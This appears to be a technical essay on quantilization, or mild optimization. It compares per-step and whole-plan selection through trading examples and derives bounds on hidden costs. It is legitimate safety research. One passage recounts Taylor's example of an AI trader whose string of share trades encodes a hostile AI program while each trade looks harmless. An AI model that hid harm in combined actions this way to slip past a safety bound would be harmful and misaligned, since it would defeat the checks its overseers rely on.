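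In a deterministic world, a resolute agent can redraw the rest of its plan each morning without weakening the bound, as long as it draws from the original top set. The reweighting by V does this. In the three-morning example, three quarters of the continuations after a first borrowing end in the top set. The resolute program keeps all of these, while a program that ranks the continuations again keeps only the better half. The bound weakens each time the agent applies a new cutoff, so a designer can keep it tighter by limiting how often that happens. At q = 0.5, four weekly policies have a limit of 2^4 = 16, while 20 daily plans have a limit of 2^20.

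### The price of a whole plan

A quantilizer that works by sampling must draw about 1/q complete plans and score all of them. Similarly, drawing answers from a language model until one shows a behaviour of probability p takes 1/p draws on average (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *PosteriorBench*).

For moderate values of q, the amount of sampling isn't the main difficulty. At q = 0.1, a whole-plan quantilizer that draws ten plans of 20 orders samples 200 orders, the same number as a per-step quantilizer that draws ten orders every morning. But a whole-plan quantilizer would have to sample about a million month-long plans to match the selection of a per-step quantilizer with q = 0.5, which draws only two orders each morning (author's arithmetic).

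Scoring takes more computation, because the program must simulate many months to estimate a policy's expected utility. Ten policies with 1,000 simulated months each require 200,000 simulated orders. A program that simulates only one month per policy will often rank a lucky policy above a good one. The bound still holds, because it is valid for any ranking and the chosen policy then runs in the real market, where the random events are independent of the simulated ones.

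Reweighting by V avoids scoring complete plans, but calculating V exactly means summing over every possible continuation. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, face this problem when they steer a model towards texts that can be judged only once they are finished. They train a network to estimate the look-ahead weights, then use the estimates to decide which half-written texts to copy and which to drop. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) treats the same weights as a value function for a model's reasoning steps, and also describes calculating them exactly as intractable.

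Errors in the estimate weaken the bound. If every estimate of V is within a factor of 1.01 of the truth, a step's ratio can be about 2% too high, because its numerator and denominator may both be off. The limit for the run can then rise by a factor of 1.5 over 20 steps and 7.3 over 100 (author's derivation).

Xun and colleagues tested how well methods that use less compute reproduce the exact conditional distribution. They used a small language model, answers of at most 50 tokens, and 21 tasks in which the chosen behaviour, such as using a profane word, had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in ten. System prompts and direct changes to the model's internal activations needed little compute but stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Training the model on genuine examples caught up with them after about a million runs and kept improving. No method was accurate with little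 compute. When training gave poor results, the cause was usually failed runs on the rarest behaviours, which offered few examples to learn from. Whether the activation changes failed depended more on the kind of behaviour than on its rarity. A quantilizer limited to a factor of 10 or 100 can draw plans and discard most of them, so it needs these shortcuts much less.

The outcomes of long plans are also hard to predict. If a program forecasts each morning's market correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it forecasts a whole month of 20 trading days correctly only 36% of the time (author's arithmetic). When the program chooses among policies, forecast errors worsen its ranking and reduce the fund's profit, but the bound still holds as long as the program samples the trader's reactions correctly. When it chooses among fixed sequences of orders, the errors can also make it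 less safe. If it draws those sequences by simulating the trader in a simulated market, the orders respond to prices that may never occur, and the 1/q bound then limits its harm only relative to someone who places those orders anyway.

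## When do the two methods coincide, and which achieves more for the same bound?

Whole-plan and per-step quantilization produce identical behaviour in a few special cases. In other cases, a fair comparison gives both methods the same limit on hidden cost, and the whole-plan method then earns at least as much as the per-step method if the world is deterministic. The world in this section is deterministic, so a plan fixes the whole run, except where chance is explicitly included. The derivations and figures are the author's own unless a source is named.

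### Cases of exact agreement

With a horizon of T = 1, a plan is a single action, so both methods rank the same options and apply the same cutoff, provided the program observes the market's state before it chooses. If it must draw a complete policy before observing the state, the two methods can differ even over one step.

With q = 1, neither method excludes anything, and both imitate the trader at any horizon.

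The methods also agree if only one morning's order affects utility, provided that tied options share probability in proportion to their base probabilities. Both programs then pick from the top fraction q on the morning that matters and imitate the trader on the rest. If tied options were instead ordered arbitrarily, the per-step program would narrow its choice on every other morning too, and its limit would rise to q^(-T) with no gain in utility.

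A less obvious case is a "weakest link" utility, which scores a run by its worst action. Suppose an auditor grades the fund's month by its worst order. An order's rank is the probability that the trader would have placed a worse one that morning, so an order in the top tenth has a rank of at least 0.9. The month's utility is the lowest rank among its orders.

1. The per-step program keeps the months in which every order has a rank of at least 1 − q.
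2. These are exactly the months whose lowest rank is at least 1 − q, so they all score higher than every other month.
3. The trader produces such a month with probability q^T, because each order lands in its morning's top fraction with probability q whatever happened before.
4. Whole-plan selection at the fraction q^T therefore keeps the same months, and both programs draw from them in proportion to the trader's probabilities.

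The two methods agree when the per-step method uses q and the whole-plan method uses q^T. If both used 0.1 over 20 mornings, the per-step program would take every order from the trader's top 10%. The whole-plan program would only require every order to be in his top 89.1%, because 0.891^20 is 0.1.

### What happens as q approaches 0

As q shrinks, whole-plan selection approaches the best plan the trader could produce. Kolb describes the same limit in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, where setting a threshold at the highest attainable return makes sampling above it equivalent to ordinary maximization. Per-step selection approaches the same plan only if the program ranks each action by its *optimal long-run value*, the most the program can still earn after that action if it chooses the best available action at every later step. Picking the top action by this measure at every step produces the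 best complete plan.

With other rankings, the per-action program can choose differently from the whole-plan program. Suppose the fund can buy into company Y on the first morning and earn 2 for certain on the second. If it buys into company X instead, the trader has a 10% chance of placing an order on the second morning that earns 10, and otherwise places one that earns nothing. A program that ranks first actions by their expected profit when the trader makes the second choice values X at 1 and Y at 2, so it buys Y however small q is. Because X can lead to 10, a program that ranks by optimal long-run value buys X, as the whole-plan program does for small q. Ranking by immediate profit can go wrong in the same way, because it ignores the second morning.

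Per-step selection also becomes a maximizer at a much larger q than whole-plan selection does. In the lending example, per-step selection already borrows every morning at q = 0.5, while whole-plan selection does so only when q falls to 0.5^20, about one in a million. In general, per-step selection maximizes when q is no larger than the base probability of the best action at each step, while whole-plan selection maximizes only when q is no larger than the product of those probabilities.

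### The comparison at equal bounds

A designer who uses the same q for both methods is comparing a limit of 1/q with a limit of q^(-T). To make the limits equal, the whole-plan program has to use the fraction q^T. In a deterministic world without ties, it then does at least as well as the per-step program on any utility function that scores complete runs:

1. Let A be the set of runs that the per-step program keeps. Its base probability is q^T, and the program makes each run in it q^(-T) times as likely as the trader does.
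2. Let B be the top fraction q^T of runs, ranked by utility. It has the same base probability, and the whole-plan program also makes each of its runs q^(-T) times as likely.
3. The worst hidden cost for either program falls entirely on runs that the program keeps, and it multiplies the trader's expected cost by q^(-T). The two worst cases are equal.
4. Set aside the runs that belong to both sets. What is left of A has the same base probability as what is left of B, and every run left in B has at least as much utility as every run left in A, because B contains the top runs.
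5. The average utility over B is therefore at least the average over A. The two are equal only if all the leftover runs tie, as they do when nothing is left over in the weakest-link case.

This is Taylor's optimality result, which Carey also proves, applied with complete runs as the options. A whole-plan quantilizer with the fraction 1/F therefore does at least as well as any method that never makes a run more than F times as likely, including best-of-n sampling at every step and quantilizing each action with a fraction that changes from day to day.

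Suppose a trader places two orders, neither of which affects the other, and the profits of the possible orders follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A per-step program with q = 0.1 accepts any pair in which both orders earn at least 1.28. A whole-plan program with the fraction 0.01 accepts any pair that earns at least 3.29 in total. Only the per-step program accepts two orders that earn 1.4 each, and only the whole-plan program accepts orders that earn 3.0 and 0.5. The whole-plan program earns more on average, 3.77 compared with 3.51.

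*soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a LessWrong post that proposes ways to limit how hard an agent optimizes, discusses drawing a plan one action at a time from a whole-plan distribution. It suggests that if two actions influence the cost independently, this will look like quantilizing each action separately. That is right if the designer limits the cost of each step separately, but not if the program ranks pairs by total profit. In the example, the orders are independent, yet about 42% of the pairs that the whole-plan program accepts contain an order outside the trader's top tenth.

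### What the comparison leaves out

Two programs with the same worst-case limit can still cause different amounts of harm under a particular hidden cost. The per-step program never makes any single order more than 1/q times as likely, whatever the horizon. A whole-plan program with the fraction q^T has no such limit, because it can accept one very unusual order if the rest of the plan is good enough. The per-step program can therefore be much safer if the hidden harm comes from individual extreme orders.

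The proof also needs the world to be deterministic. In the earlier market example, there are 1,000 possible opening states, and in each the trader independently places a good order worth 1 or a poor one worth 0. A per-step program with q = 0.5 chooses after the state is known, so it always places the good order and earns 1. A program that draws a complete policy from the top half of policies earns only about 0.513. Both programs have a limit of 2 on hidden cost, but the per-step program earns nearly twice as much.

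The claim that both programs choose from the same set of options fails when chance is involved, because the per-step program adapts to each state separately. It makes the policy that is good in every state 2^1,000 times as likely as it is for the trader. But only one state occurs in each run, so any given run is at most twice as likely. The equal-bound result therefore favours whole-plan selection when the program's own choices decide how a run goes, but provides little guidance when the program mostly reacts to events.

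### One hundred independent orders

These differences can be large over a longer run. Suppose the fund now places 100 orders, none of which affects the others. As before, the profits of the trader's possible orders on any morning follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the program knows each order's profit in advance. The trader's monthly total has mean 0 and standard deviation √100 = 10.

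All four calculations use the average of the top fraction of a normal distribution. In standard deviations above the mean, this average equals the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff divided by the fraction. For the top tenth, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and the height there is 0.1755, so the average is 0.1755/0.1 = 1.755 standard deviations above the mean.

- *One plan from the top tenth.* The total has a standard deviation of 10, so the average total is 10 × 1.755 = 17.5.
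- *A new plan every morning from the top tenth.* When k orders remain, their total has a standard deviation of √k, and the top tenth of plans earn 1.755 × √k on average. The k orders contribute equally, so the one the program places earns 1.755/√k. This is 0.18 on the first morning and 1.755 on the last. The sum of 1/√k for k from 1 to 100 is 18.59, which gives a total of 1.755 × 18.59 = 32.6.
- *Per-step selection from the top tenth.* Every order earns 1.755 on average, so the total is 100 × 1.755 = 175.5.
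- *One plan from the top 0.1^100.* The cutoff for a fraction of 10^-100 is 21.27 standard deviations. This far out, the average above the cutoff is close to the cutoff plus one divided by the cutoff, or 21.27 + 0.05 = 21.32. The total is 10 × 21.32 = 213.2.

| Method | Expected total | Average per order | Limit on the hidden cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One plan from the top tenth | 17.5 | 0.18 | 10 |
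| A new plan every morning from the top tenth | 32.6 | 0.33 | 10^100 |
| Per-step selection from the top tenth | 175.5 | 1.75 | 10^100 |
| One plan from the top 0.1^100 | 213.2 | 2.13 | 10^100 |

Re-planning has the worst trade-off in the table, because it earns less than a fifth as much as per-step selection and has the same worst-case limit. If a possible first order earns an enormous profit, almost any set of later orders will put the plan in the top tenth, so the program makes that first order nearly 10 times as likely as the trader does. This can happen on all 100 mornings. Typical runs are much less unusual than the limit suggests. A plan from the top tenth uses 3.3 bits of selection, so with k orders remaining the first one accounts for at most 3.3/k bits on average. Over the whole run, this adds up to at most about 17 bits, compared with 332 for per-step selection.

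The last two rows have the same limit but spread the risk differently. The trader places an order that earns more than 3 about once in 740 mornings. Under per-step selection, such orders are 10 times as common, at 1.35%. Under the extreme whole-plan selector, they make up about 19% of orders, roughly 140 times the trader's rate. If large profits tend to come from dangerous trades, this difference in frequency could matter more to the designer than an extra 38 units of profit.

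### What per-step selection pays for its gain

Per-step selection at 0.1 earns ten times as much as one plan from the top tenth, but it uses 100 times as many bits of selection. The extra profit therefore doesn't show that choosing step by step is the better method. A whole-plan selector could match the per-step program's 175.5 with a fraction of about 10^-68, which uses 226 bits instead of 332. When both methods have the same limit, the whole-plan program earns more at every level of selection in this example:

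| Fraction q at each step | Limit for both methods | Per-step total | Whole-plan total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.977 | 10 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 79.8 | 115.7 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 10^100 | 175.5 | 213.2 | 1.21 |
| 0.01 | 10^200 | 266.5 | 302.4 | 1.13 |

The whole-plan program's advantage is largest when the limit is strict, which is when a designer would want to use the guarantee. It also grows with the horizon. For 1,000 orders and a limit of 10, a whole-plan program earns 55.5 and a per-step program only 7.2. The per-step program must spread its 3.3 bits evenly over the mornings, so it can only avoid the trader's very worst orders. The whole-plan program can combine an excellent order on one morning with an ordinary one on the next.

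As q shrinks, the ratio in the last column falls towards 1, but the difference between the totals doesn't disappear. Normal distributions have no highest value, so there is no best plan for both programs to converge on.

### Why one mild choice changes so little

The single plan from the top tenth improves the average order by only 0.18 standard deviations, from the middle of the trader's range to about his 57th percentile. Someone who watched the program place a few orders could hardly tell it from the trader. Per-step selection moves the average order to about the 96th percentile.

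The improvement per order shrinks further as the plan gets longer. Good and bad orders tend to cancel out, so the best tenth of months differ little from ordinary ones in profit per order. The total profit from one choice grows with √T, so the profit per order is 1.755/√T, which is below 0.02 with 10,000 orders. A mild whole-plan quantilizer is therefore safe over long horizons partly because it barely improves the profit per order.

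This depends on the orders being independent, and a real person's orders probably aren't. If the trader has good months and bad months, with a correlation of only 0.1 between the profits of any two orders, the standard deviation of his total rises from 10 to 33. A plan from the top tenth then earns 57.9 instead of 17.5, with the same limit of 10. If all the orders in a month were equally good, the plan would earn 175.5, as much as per-step selection does in the independent case. Choosing a whole plan helps most when the base distribution contains plans that are good throughout, so a mixture of skilled and unskilled traders would be a better base distribution than one trader whose luck varies from day to day.

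### The selector that sampling cannot build

The last row of the first table is only a mathematical comparison, because selecting from the top 10^-100 of plans would take about 10^100 draws of 100 orders each, far more than any computer could make. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about making quantilizers from models trained to imitate people, concludes that best-of-n sampling gains few bits for the computation it requires, and that using bigger models trained for longer would probably be more competitive.

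Even the best of a billion plans would earn only about 61 on average, and drawing them would mean sampling 100 billion orders. A per-step program that draws ten orders each morning and places the best one needs only 1,000 samples and earns about 154. This is less than 175.5 because the best of ten random draws is, on average, slightly worse than a draw from the exact top tenth. Needing so few samples is a strong practical reason to choose step by step, but it works against safety. The per-step guarantee is so weak because the method applies a large amount of selection, more than anyone could apply by sampling complete plans.

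Drawing a plan one order at a time, using the chance V that the run will end in the top set, avoids sampling 10^100 plans. V is easy to calculate in this example from the profit so far and the number of orders left, because the remaining profits follow a known normal distribution. *Scalable Soft Optimization* points out that the program must keep track of past rewards here, since how selective it should be now depends on how much it has already earned. A per-step program doesn't need this total.

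Real tasks rarely come with a formula for V. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests that a planner could draw the parts of a plan in whatever order is easiest, for instance by working backwards from the goal through intermediate steps. A commenter on the post objects that a distribution over policies can rarely be split exactly this way. An approximate split would loosen the limit in the same way as errors in V.

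## When does the cost grow by only 1/q, however long the run?

The single-choice limit of 1/q holds for any number of steps if the hidden cost is a sum with one term per step and nothing done at one step affects the others. The general limit of q^(-T) is higher because it also covers harms that need a particular order on every morning of the run. Most harms need particular orders on fewer mornings, so their limit is lower.

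### Separate games

Taylor analysed repeated games in September 2015, in the earliest of the posts on LessWrong's quantilization page. In her simplest case, an agent plays two games that have nothing to do with each other. The total utility is the sum of the two utilities, and the total hidden cost is the sum of the two hidden costs. The argument works for any number of games:

1. In each game, the single-choice bound limits the quantilizer's expected cost to 1/q times that of the base distribution.
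2. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected total cost is the sum of the expected costs of the games.
3. Every term in this sum is at most 1/q times its base value, so the total is too.

Suppose a program orders the fund's office supplies in small, separate purchases, one a day. One time in 1,000, an office manager doing the same job would buy from a supplier that underpays its workers. A program that picks from the manager's top tenth does so at most one time in 100. Over 20 purchases, the expected number of bad ones is 0.02 for the manager and at most 0.2 for the program. Over 1,000 purchases, it is 1 for the manager and at most 10 for the program. The bound is 10 times the manager's number in both cases, although the amount of harm grows with the length of the run for both the manager and the program.

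In this setting, no other method earns more than quantilizing each game separately under the same limit. If the hidden cost might lie in any one of the games, then to keep every possible cost within a factor of 1/q, no action in any game can be more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. Total utility is the sum of the utilities from each game, so the best strategy is to quantilize each game separately (author's derivation). For the 100 independent orders of the previous section, the limit for per-step selection from the top tenth falls from 10^100 to 10. Selecting a single plan from the top tenth has the same limit of 10 but earns a tenth as much.

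### Two ways to behave poorly

The poor behaviour in repeated games that MIRI mentions could be either of two problems. Drawing once for the whole series barely improves any one game, and drawing separately for each game can push the cost above the 1/q limit if the harm comes from combinations of choices.

Taylor illustrated the second problem with a game in which the player names a number between 0 and 1 and wins that amount. The base distribution picks every number with equal probability, the agent plays twice, and q is one eighth. Quantilizing each game separately gives two numbers both above 0.875, while quantilizing the pair gives any two numbers that add up to at least 1.5. If all of the hidden cost lies in pairs with both numbers above 0.875, an agent that quantilizes each game always incurs it, 64 times as often as the base distribution. An agent that quantilizes the pair incurs it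 8 times as often, which is exactly the 1/q limit.

### Harms that need several steps together

Between separate harms and harms that depend on the whole run are those that depend on a few steps. Suppose the hidden cost is a sum of terms, each of which depends on the actions at no more than k steps, and that neither the market's situation nor the base distribution reacts to earlier orders. The factor is then at most q^(-k) for any horizon (author's derivation):

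1. Take one term of the sum and the k steps it depends on.
2. Whatever happened before, the quantilizer makes the action at each of these steps at most 1/q times as likely, so it makes any combination of the k actions at most q^(-k) times as likely.
3. The actions at all the other steps make no difference to this term, so their ratios don't enter the calculation.
4. The term's expected value is therefore at most q^(-k) times its base value. Adding up the terms gives the same limit for the total.

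The k steps needn't be next to each other. With k = 1 this is Taylor's result, and with k = T it is the general limit.

Trades that crash a market only in combination are harms of this kind. Suppose heavy selling on three mornings in a row sets off a crash. The trader sells heavily on one morning in 100, and the program's utility function ranks heavy selling in the top tenth of his orders. At q = 0.1, the program sells heavily on one morning in ten. The chance that any given three mornings in a row set off a crash is therefore one in a million for the trader and one in 1,000 for the program. The expected number of stretches that set off a crash is 1,000 times higher for the program than for the trader, both over a month of 20 mornings, which contains 18 such stretches, and over a year of 250 mornings, which contains 248.

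A similar limit holds if three heavy-selling mornings anywhere in the month are enough. If we strike out each of the program's heavy-selling mornings with probability 0.9, those that remain are exactly as common as the trader's. When the program sells heavily on at least three mornings, the first three all remain with probability 0.1^3, so the program's risk is at most 1,000 times the trader's. In a month of 20 mornings, the trader's risk is about 0.1% and the program's is 32%, or 322 times as high (author's calculations).

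### Harms that build up

The total cost can be the sum of each morning's cost without those costs being separate, because an order may change the situation in which later orders take effect. The hidden cost on morning t can then depend on everything the program has done so far. The run up to morning t has a density ratio of at most q^(-t), so the expected cost on that morning is at most q^(-t) times its base value. At q = 0.5, the first morning's expected cost can double, and the tenth morning's can grow 1,024-fold.

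A safeguard that weakens a little at a time can reach this limit. Suppose each month begins with a temporary cap on the fund's trade size. Every morning the trader is equally likely to make the cap permanent, which ends the danger for the rest of the month, or to let it double. While the cap is temporary, the fund has a hidden expected loss of $2,000 on the first morning, and this loss doubles each morning after that. The trader leaves the cap temporary through morning t with probability 0.5^t, so his expected loss is $1,000 on every morning and $10,000 over ten mornings.

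Larger trades are more profitable, so a program that quantilizes at q = 0.5 lets the cap double each morning. Over ten mornings it loses $2,046,000, about 205 times as much as the trader (author's example). The general limit for ten steps is 1,024 times the trader's loss.

The factor of 205 is the average of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024, and it applies whenever the base cost is equal at every step. The improvement on the general limit is modest. For long runs it is a factor of about T × (1 − q), which is 5 here, and the limit still doubles with every extra morning. With milder selection, at q = 0.9 and T = 10, the general limit is only 2.9 and the summed one only 1.9.

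The timing of the base distribution's costs also matters. If all of the trader's hidden cost falls on the last morning, the summed limit equals the general one. If his expected cost falls by 20% every morning, as it might when most of the danger lies in setting up a new account, a program with q = 0.9 has at most twice his total expected cost, however long it runs, because the base cost shrinks faster than the factor grows (author's derivation).

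### Resetting the state

If something restores the starting situation every k steps, the factor stops growing, because a harm can depend on at most the k actions since the last reset. The factor is then at most q^(-k) for any horizon. Suppose the fund's manager in the example restores the original temporary cap every Monday. The program's daily losses run from $2,000 to $32,000 over a five-day week and total $62,000, against $5,000 for the trader. The factor is 12.4 whether the program runs for two weeks or ten years.

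Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), a mathematical theory of ideal agents, defines the strict version of this condition. It divides an agent's interactions into episodes. The agent's observations in one episode depend only on its actions in that episode, and are statistically independent of its observations in the others. For a quantilizer, k is the length of the longest episode. Hutter considers the assumption too restrictive to cover all problems in AI, but notes that it often holds in practice, when an agent solves one problem after another.

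The agent may remember earlier episodes without weakening the bound. For example, a program could change its ranking of orders every Monday based on the previous week, because the proof holds for any ranking. But the market and the base distribution have to start afresh each episode (author's observation).

Resets at random times also limit the factor for all horizons if they are frequent enough. If an auditor restores the original cap each morning with probability r, whatever the program has done, and the base cost is the same at every step, the factor is at most r/(r + q − 1), provided r is greater than 1 − q. At q = 0.5, an auditor who steps in on 60% of mornings limits the factor to 6, but one who steps in on 50% or fewer sets no such limit. At q = 0.9, stepping in on 20% of mornings limits it to 2 (author's derivation).

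The table compares the limits at q = 0.5 (author's calculations). Its third and fourth rows assume equal base cost at every step.

| How the harm arises | Example | Limit for 10 steps | Limit for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each step separately | Small purchases | 2 | 2 |
| From three steps together | Heavy selling that crashes a market | 8 | 8 |
| By building up, with a reset every five steps | A trading cap restored every Monday | 12.4 | 12.4 |
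| By building up, with no reset | A trading cap that keeps doubling | 205 | about 105,000 |
| In any way at all | A loan called in after an unbroken run of borrowing | 1,024 | about 1.05 million |

### Links between steps that are easy to miss

The 1/q limit holds even if a recession makes every morning of a month riskier, as long as the program's orders didn't cause the recession. The costs on different mornings are then correlated, but the expected value of their sum is still the sum of their expected values. The limit can fail when the correlation comes from the agent's own choices, because a particular pattern of choices can be far more likely under the agent than under the base distribution, even if each choice is only slightly more likely.

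Taylor gave an extreme case in which an AI trader buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution does either with equal probability. A computer elsewhere records each choice as a 0 or a 1, and after a million choices it runs the record as a program. If the choices encode a hostile AI, the result is a disaster. No single choice is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, so anyone who assumes that costs add up minute by minute will conclude that this trader is at most twice as dangerous as one that flips a coin. Taylor notes that quantilizing each minute separately would not produce such a program. Her objection is to the assumption, which would lead people to accept a trader they should reject.

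The base distribution can also create a link, even if each order causes harm separately and the market never reacts. Suppose the program's model of human trading is a mixture. With probability 0.999 the trader is careful and borrows on half of all mornings. With probability 0.001 he is reckless, borrows every morning, and forges the loan papers on 1% of mornings. The model predicts the next order from the record of earlier orders, which shows only whether the fund borrowed.

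A program with q = 0.5 prefers to borrow, so it borrows every morning, and each time its record becomes more typical of the reckless trader. After ten mornings, the model assigns the reckless trader a probability of 51%. Its predicted probability that the next order will involve forgery has risen about 500-fold, before the program has selected anything on the eleventh morning (author's example). A designer can remove this link by sampling from the trader's average habits each morning, without conditioning on the program's own record. The copy is then less faithful, since a real trader remembers what he did yesterday.

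Other people's memories can also carry effects forward. Suppose the fund's trader and a rival each copy what the other did the day before. Neither remembers more than one day, yet if the fund places an aggressive order on the first day, the rival places one on the second, the fund on the third, and so on for the rest of the run (author's example). Restoring the fund's accounts doesn't count as a reset if the rival's memory is left intact.

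### How much independence can a designer assume?

The case for per-step selection depends largely on independence, which gives the method the lowest possible cost bound for its level of profit and lets it use only a handful of samples at each step. Taylor's intuition was that quantilizing each game separately is usually not dangerous. She asked whether some condition on the hidden cost could allow this while ruling out the trader who spells out a hostile program.

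Requiring each harm to depend on at most k steps isn't enough to keep the growth to 1/q however long the run. At q = 0.5, an agent that always takes the option it ranks higher makes its sequence of k choices 2^k times as likely as the base distribution does. The trader who spells out the program has the same ratio on every stretch of k choices, so a test limited to stretches of this length can't distinguish the two agents (author's derivation).

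A deeper difficulty is that independence is an assumption about the hidden cost, and the original bound did not require one. A designer who assumes that hidden costs add up step by step is claiming to know something about harms that, by definition, nobody has listed. The assumption is often false when orders leave debts, habits and reactions behind. Past records can rarely test it, since they seldom contain the necessary long combinations of orders.

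The limit can rise sharply if the independence assumption is even slightly wrong. Suppose 99.9% of the trader's expected hidden cost arises separately on each morning, and the remaining 0.1% could depend on the whole month in any way. At q = 0.5 and T = 20, the limit is 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 1,048,576, or about 1,051, compared with 2 under full independence. To keep the limit below 4, the share that depends on the whole month must be less than about two parts in a million (author's calculations). No designer could establish from observation that the share is that small.

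Independence is easier to justify when the designer creates it. An agent that solves separate problems, each in a fresh copy of its environment, satisfies Hutter's condition by construction, as long as nothing leaks between the copies. Resets also allow stronger selection for the same limit. To keep the factor for any possible harm within 10, a program that runs for a year of 250 mornings must keep a fraction of at least 0.991 at each step. With a full reset every Monday, it can keep as little as 0.63.

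A designer may also be able to vouch for independence in only one area. MIRI mentions a variant that Taylor calls "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires low impact within a restricted domain but not overall. Similarly, the fund could check that its purchases of office supplies have no lasting effects, quantilize those at 0.1 and treat its trades much more cautiously. Mild selection on the trades limits the expected harm if the designer is wrong about independence. With the same 0.1% share of harms that depend on the whole month, a program that keeps the top 90% at each step has a limit of 1.12 over 20 mornings, barely above the 1.11 it would have if every harm were separate.

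## Can limiting how often each state is visited give a better bound?

Many different sequences of orders over a month can leave the fund with the same debt. If a hidden harm depends only on the fund's current debt, a bound that counts each sequence separately is too pessimistic. A *finite Markov decision process* is a model with finitely many states and actions, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

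For processes of this kind, Vanessa Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) shows how to find the best policy when the designer penalizes the agent for visiting any state much more often than a trusted policy does. The cost bound then depends on the ratio between the agent's state-visit distribution and the trusted policy's, and in some processes that ratio stops growing with the horizon.

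### A penalty attached to states

In Kosoy's model, each state has a known reward and an unknown, non-negative penalty, which is the hidden cost. A run's total reward and total penalty are weighted sums over its steps, with weights that add up to 1. The weights might be equal, or they might follow *geometric discounting*, in which each step's weight is a fixed fraction of the previous step's. A *reference policy*, here the trader's habits, replaces the base distribution.

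The penalty is scaled so that its average under the reference policy is at most 1, and a constant η (eta) converts it into units of reward. So η is the largest average hidden cost that the designer thinks the trader's own behaviour might carry. Let Z(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s, using the same weights. The agent then maximizes

expected reward − η × (the largest value of Z(s) for the agent divided by Z(s) for the reference policy).

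The second term is the worst hidden cost that an adversary could arrange. Let M be the largest ratio. As with a single choice, the agent's expected penalty is at most M times the reference policy's, which is at most 1, so the agent's is at most M. An adversary can reach M, as in Carey's proof, by putting the whole penalty on the most over-visited state. If the trader spends 5% of his evenings in that state, a penalty of 20 there averages 1 for the trader and M for the agent.

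The adversary can make the penalty arbitrarily large in any state the trader never enters, so the agent avoids those states entirely.

When there is only one choice and each option leads to its own state, this is the ordinary quantilizer. With η = 0.1, the best policy for the trading example in the first section is to quantilize at q = 0.05, and Carey's analysis gives the same answer for an average hidden cost of 0.1. Kosoy's model also generalizes the repeated games of the previous section to games in which one choice affects the next.

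The penalty can also represent how much the reward function overstates the true reward. If η is the average overstatement under the reference policy, the agent maximizes a lower bound on its true reward.

Later work found the same link between penalties and adversaries in reinforcement learning more broadly. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) proves that a policy that maximizes a concave function of its state-and-action visits is also the best policy against an adversary who chooses the rewards, and that the function determines what the adversary can do. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) works out which rewards the adversary can choose when the penalty is the KL divergence or one of its relatives. These penalties limit an average over states, so they allow a very large ratio in a state that the agent rarely visits, whereas Kosoy's penalty depends only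 on the largest ratio.

### Why the state-visit ratio never exceeds the trajectory ratio

Let M now be the largest density ratio of any trajectory, which for a per-step quantilizer is at most q^(-T).

1. The probability that the agent is in state s at step t is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that are in s at step t.
2. Each of these trajectories is at most M times as likely under the agent as under the reference policy, so their sum is too.
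3. Z(s) is a weighted average of these probabilities over the steps. It is therefore also at most M times the reference policy's value.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* contains a sharper version. The ratio for a state and action at a given step is the average of the trajectory ratios over all the reference policy's runs that take that action in that state at that step. This average can't exceed the largest trajectory ratio, and it can be far below it if most of those runs have low ratios.

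The *data processing inequality* is the general principle that grouping observations never makes two distributions easier to distinguish. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves it for a family of measures that includes the logarithm of the largest ratio. A list of visited states summarizes the trajectory, so its largest ratio is no larger than the trajectory's.

### When many paths lead to the same state

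Suppose the fund's debt can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units. Each morning the trader borrows one unit or repays one, with equal probability. An order to borrow at the limit, or to repay when nothing is owed, leaves the debt unchanged. The fund starts the month with no debt. A program that quantilizes every morning at q = 0.5 always borrows.

The program reaches the limit on the fourth evening and stays there, so it spends 17 of 20 evenings at the limit. The trader spends 2.6 evenings there on average, having arrived by many different routes. Any hidden cost that depends only on the evening's debt is therefore at most 6.5 times as high for the program as for the trader (author's calculations, with equal weight on every evening):

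| Mornings | Largest trajectory ratio | Largest state-visit ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8.9 |
| 20 | about 1.05 million | 6.5 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 5.2 |

The state-visit ratio falls as the run gets longer. In the long run, the trader spends a fifth of his evenings at each debt level and the program spends all of them at the highest, so the ratio approaches 5. More generally, if the reference policy spends at least a share m of its time in every state, no policy can have a ratio above 1/m.

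The improvement disappears if different paths don't lead to the same state. In the earlier example of a trading cap that doubles until someone makes it permanent, only one sequence of orders leads to the largest cap. After ten mornings, the program is 1,024 times as likely as the trader to have reached that cap, and also 1,024 times as likely to have followed the sequence that leads to it.

### What the best policy looks like

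A designer can also fix a cap on the state-visit ratio and maximize reward within it, which is nearly equivalent to Kosoy's formula. Suppose the fund's daily profit equals its debt level, and the designer wants no debt level to be more than twice as common as under the trader in the long run. The best policy is to borrow every time the debt is 0, 1 or 2, and to borrow or repay with equal probability, as the trader does, when it is 3 or 4. The fund then spends 20% of its evenings at level 2 and 40% at each of levels 3 and 4 (author's calculations):

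| Policy | Average daily profit | Largest state-visit ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The trader | 2 | 1 |
| Per-step quantilizer with q = 0.82 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Best policy with a cap of 2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Per-step quantilizer with q = 0.5 | 4 | 5 |

The best policy with a cap of 2 gets more reward than the per-step quantilizer with the same ratio because it selects strongly where that barely raises the ratio and not at all elsewhere. The per-step quantilizer applies the same fraction everywhere.

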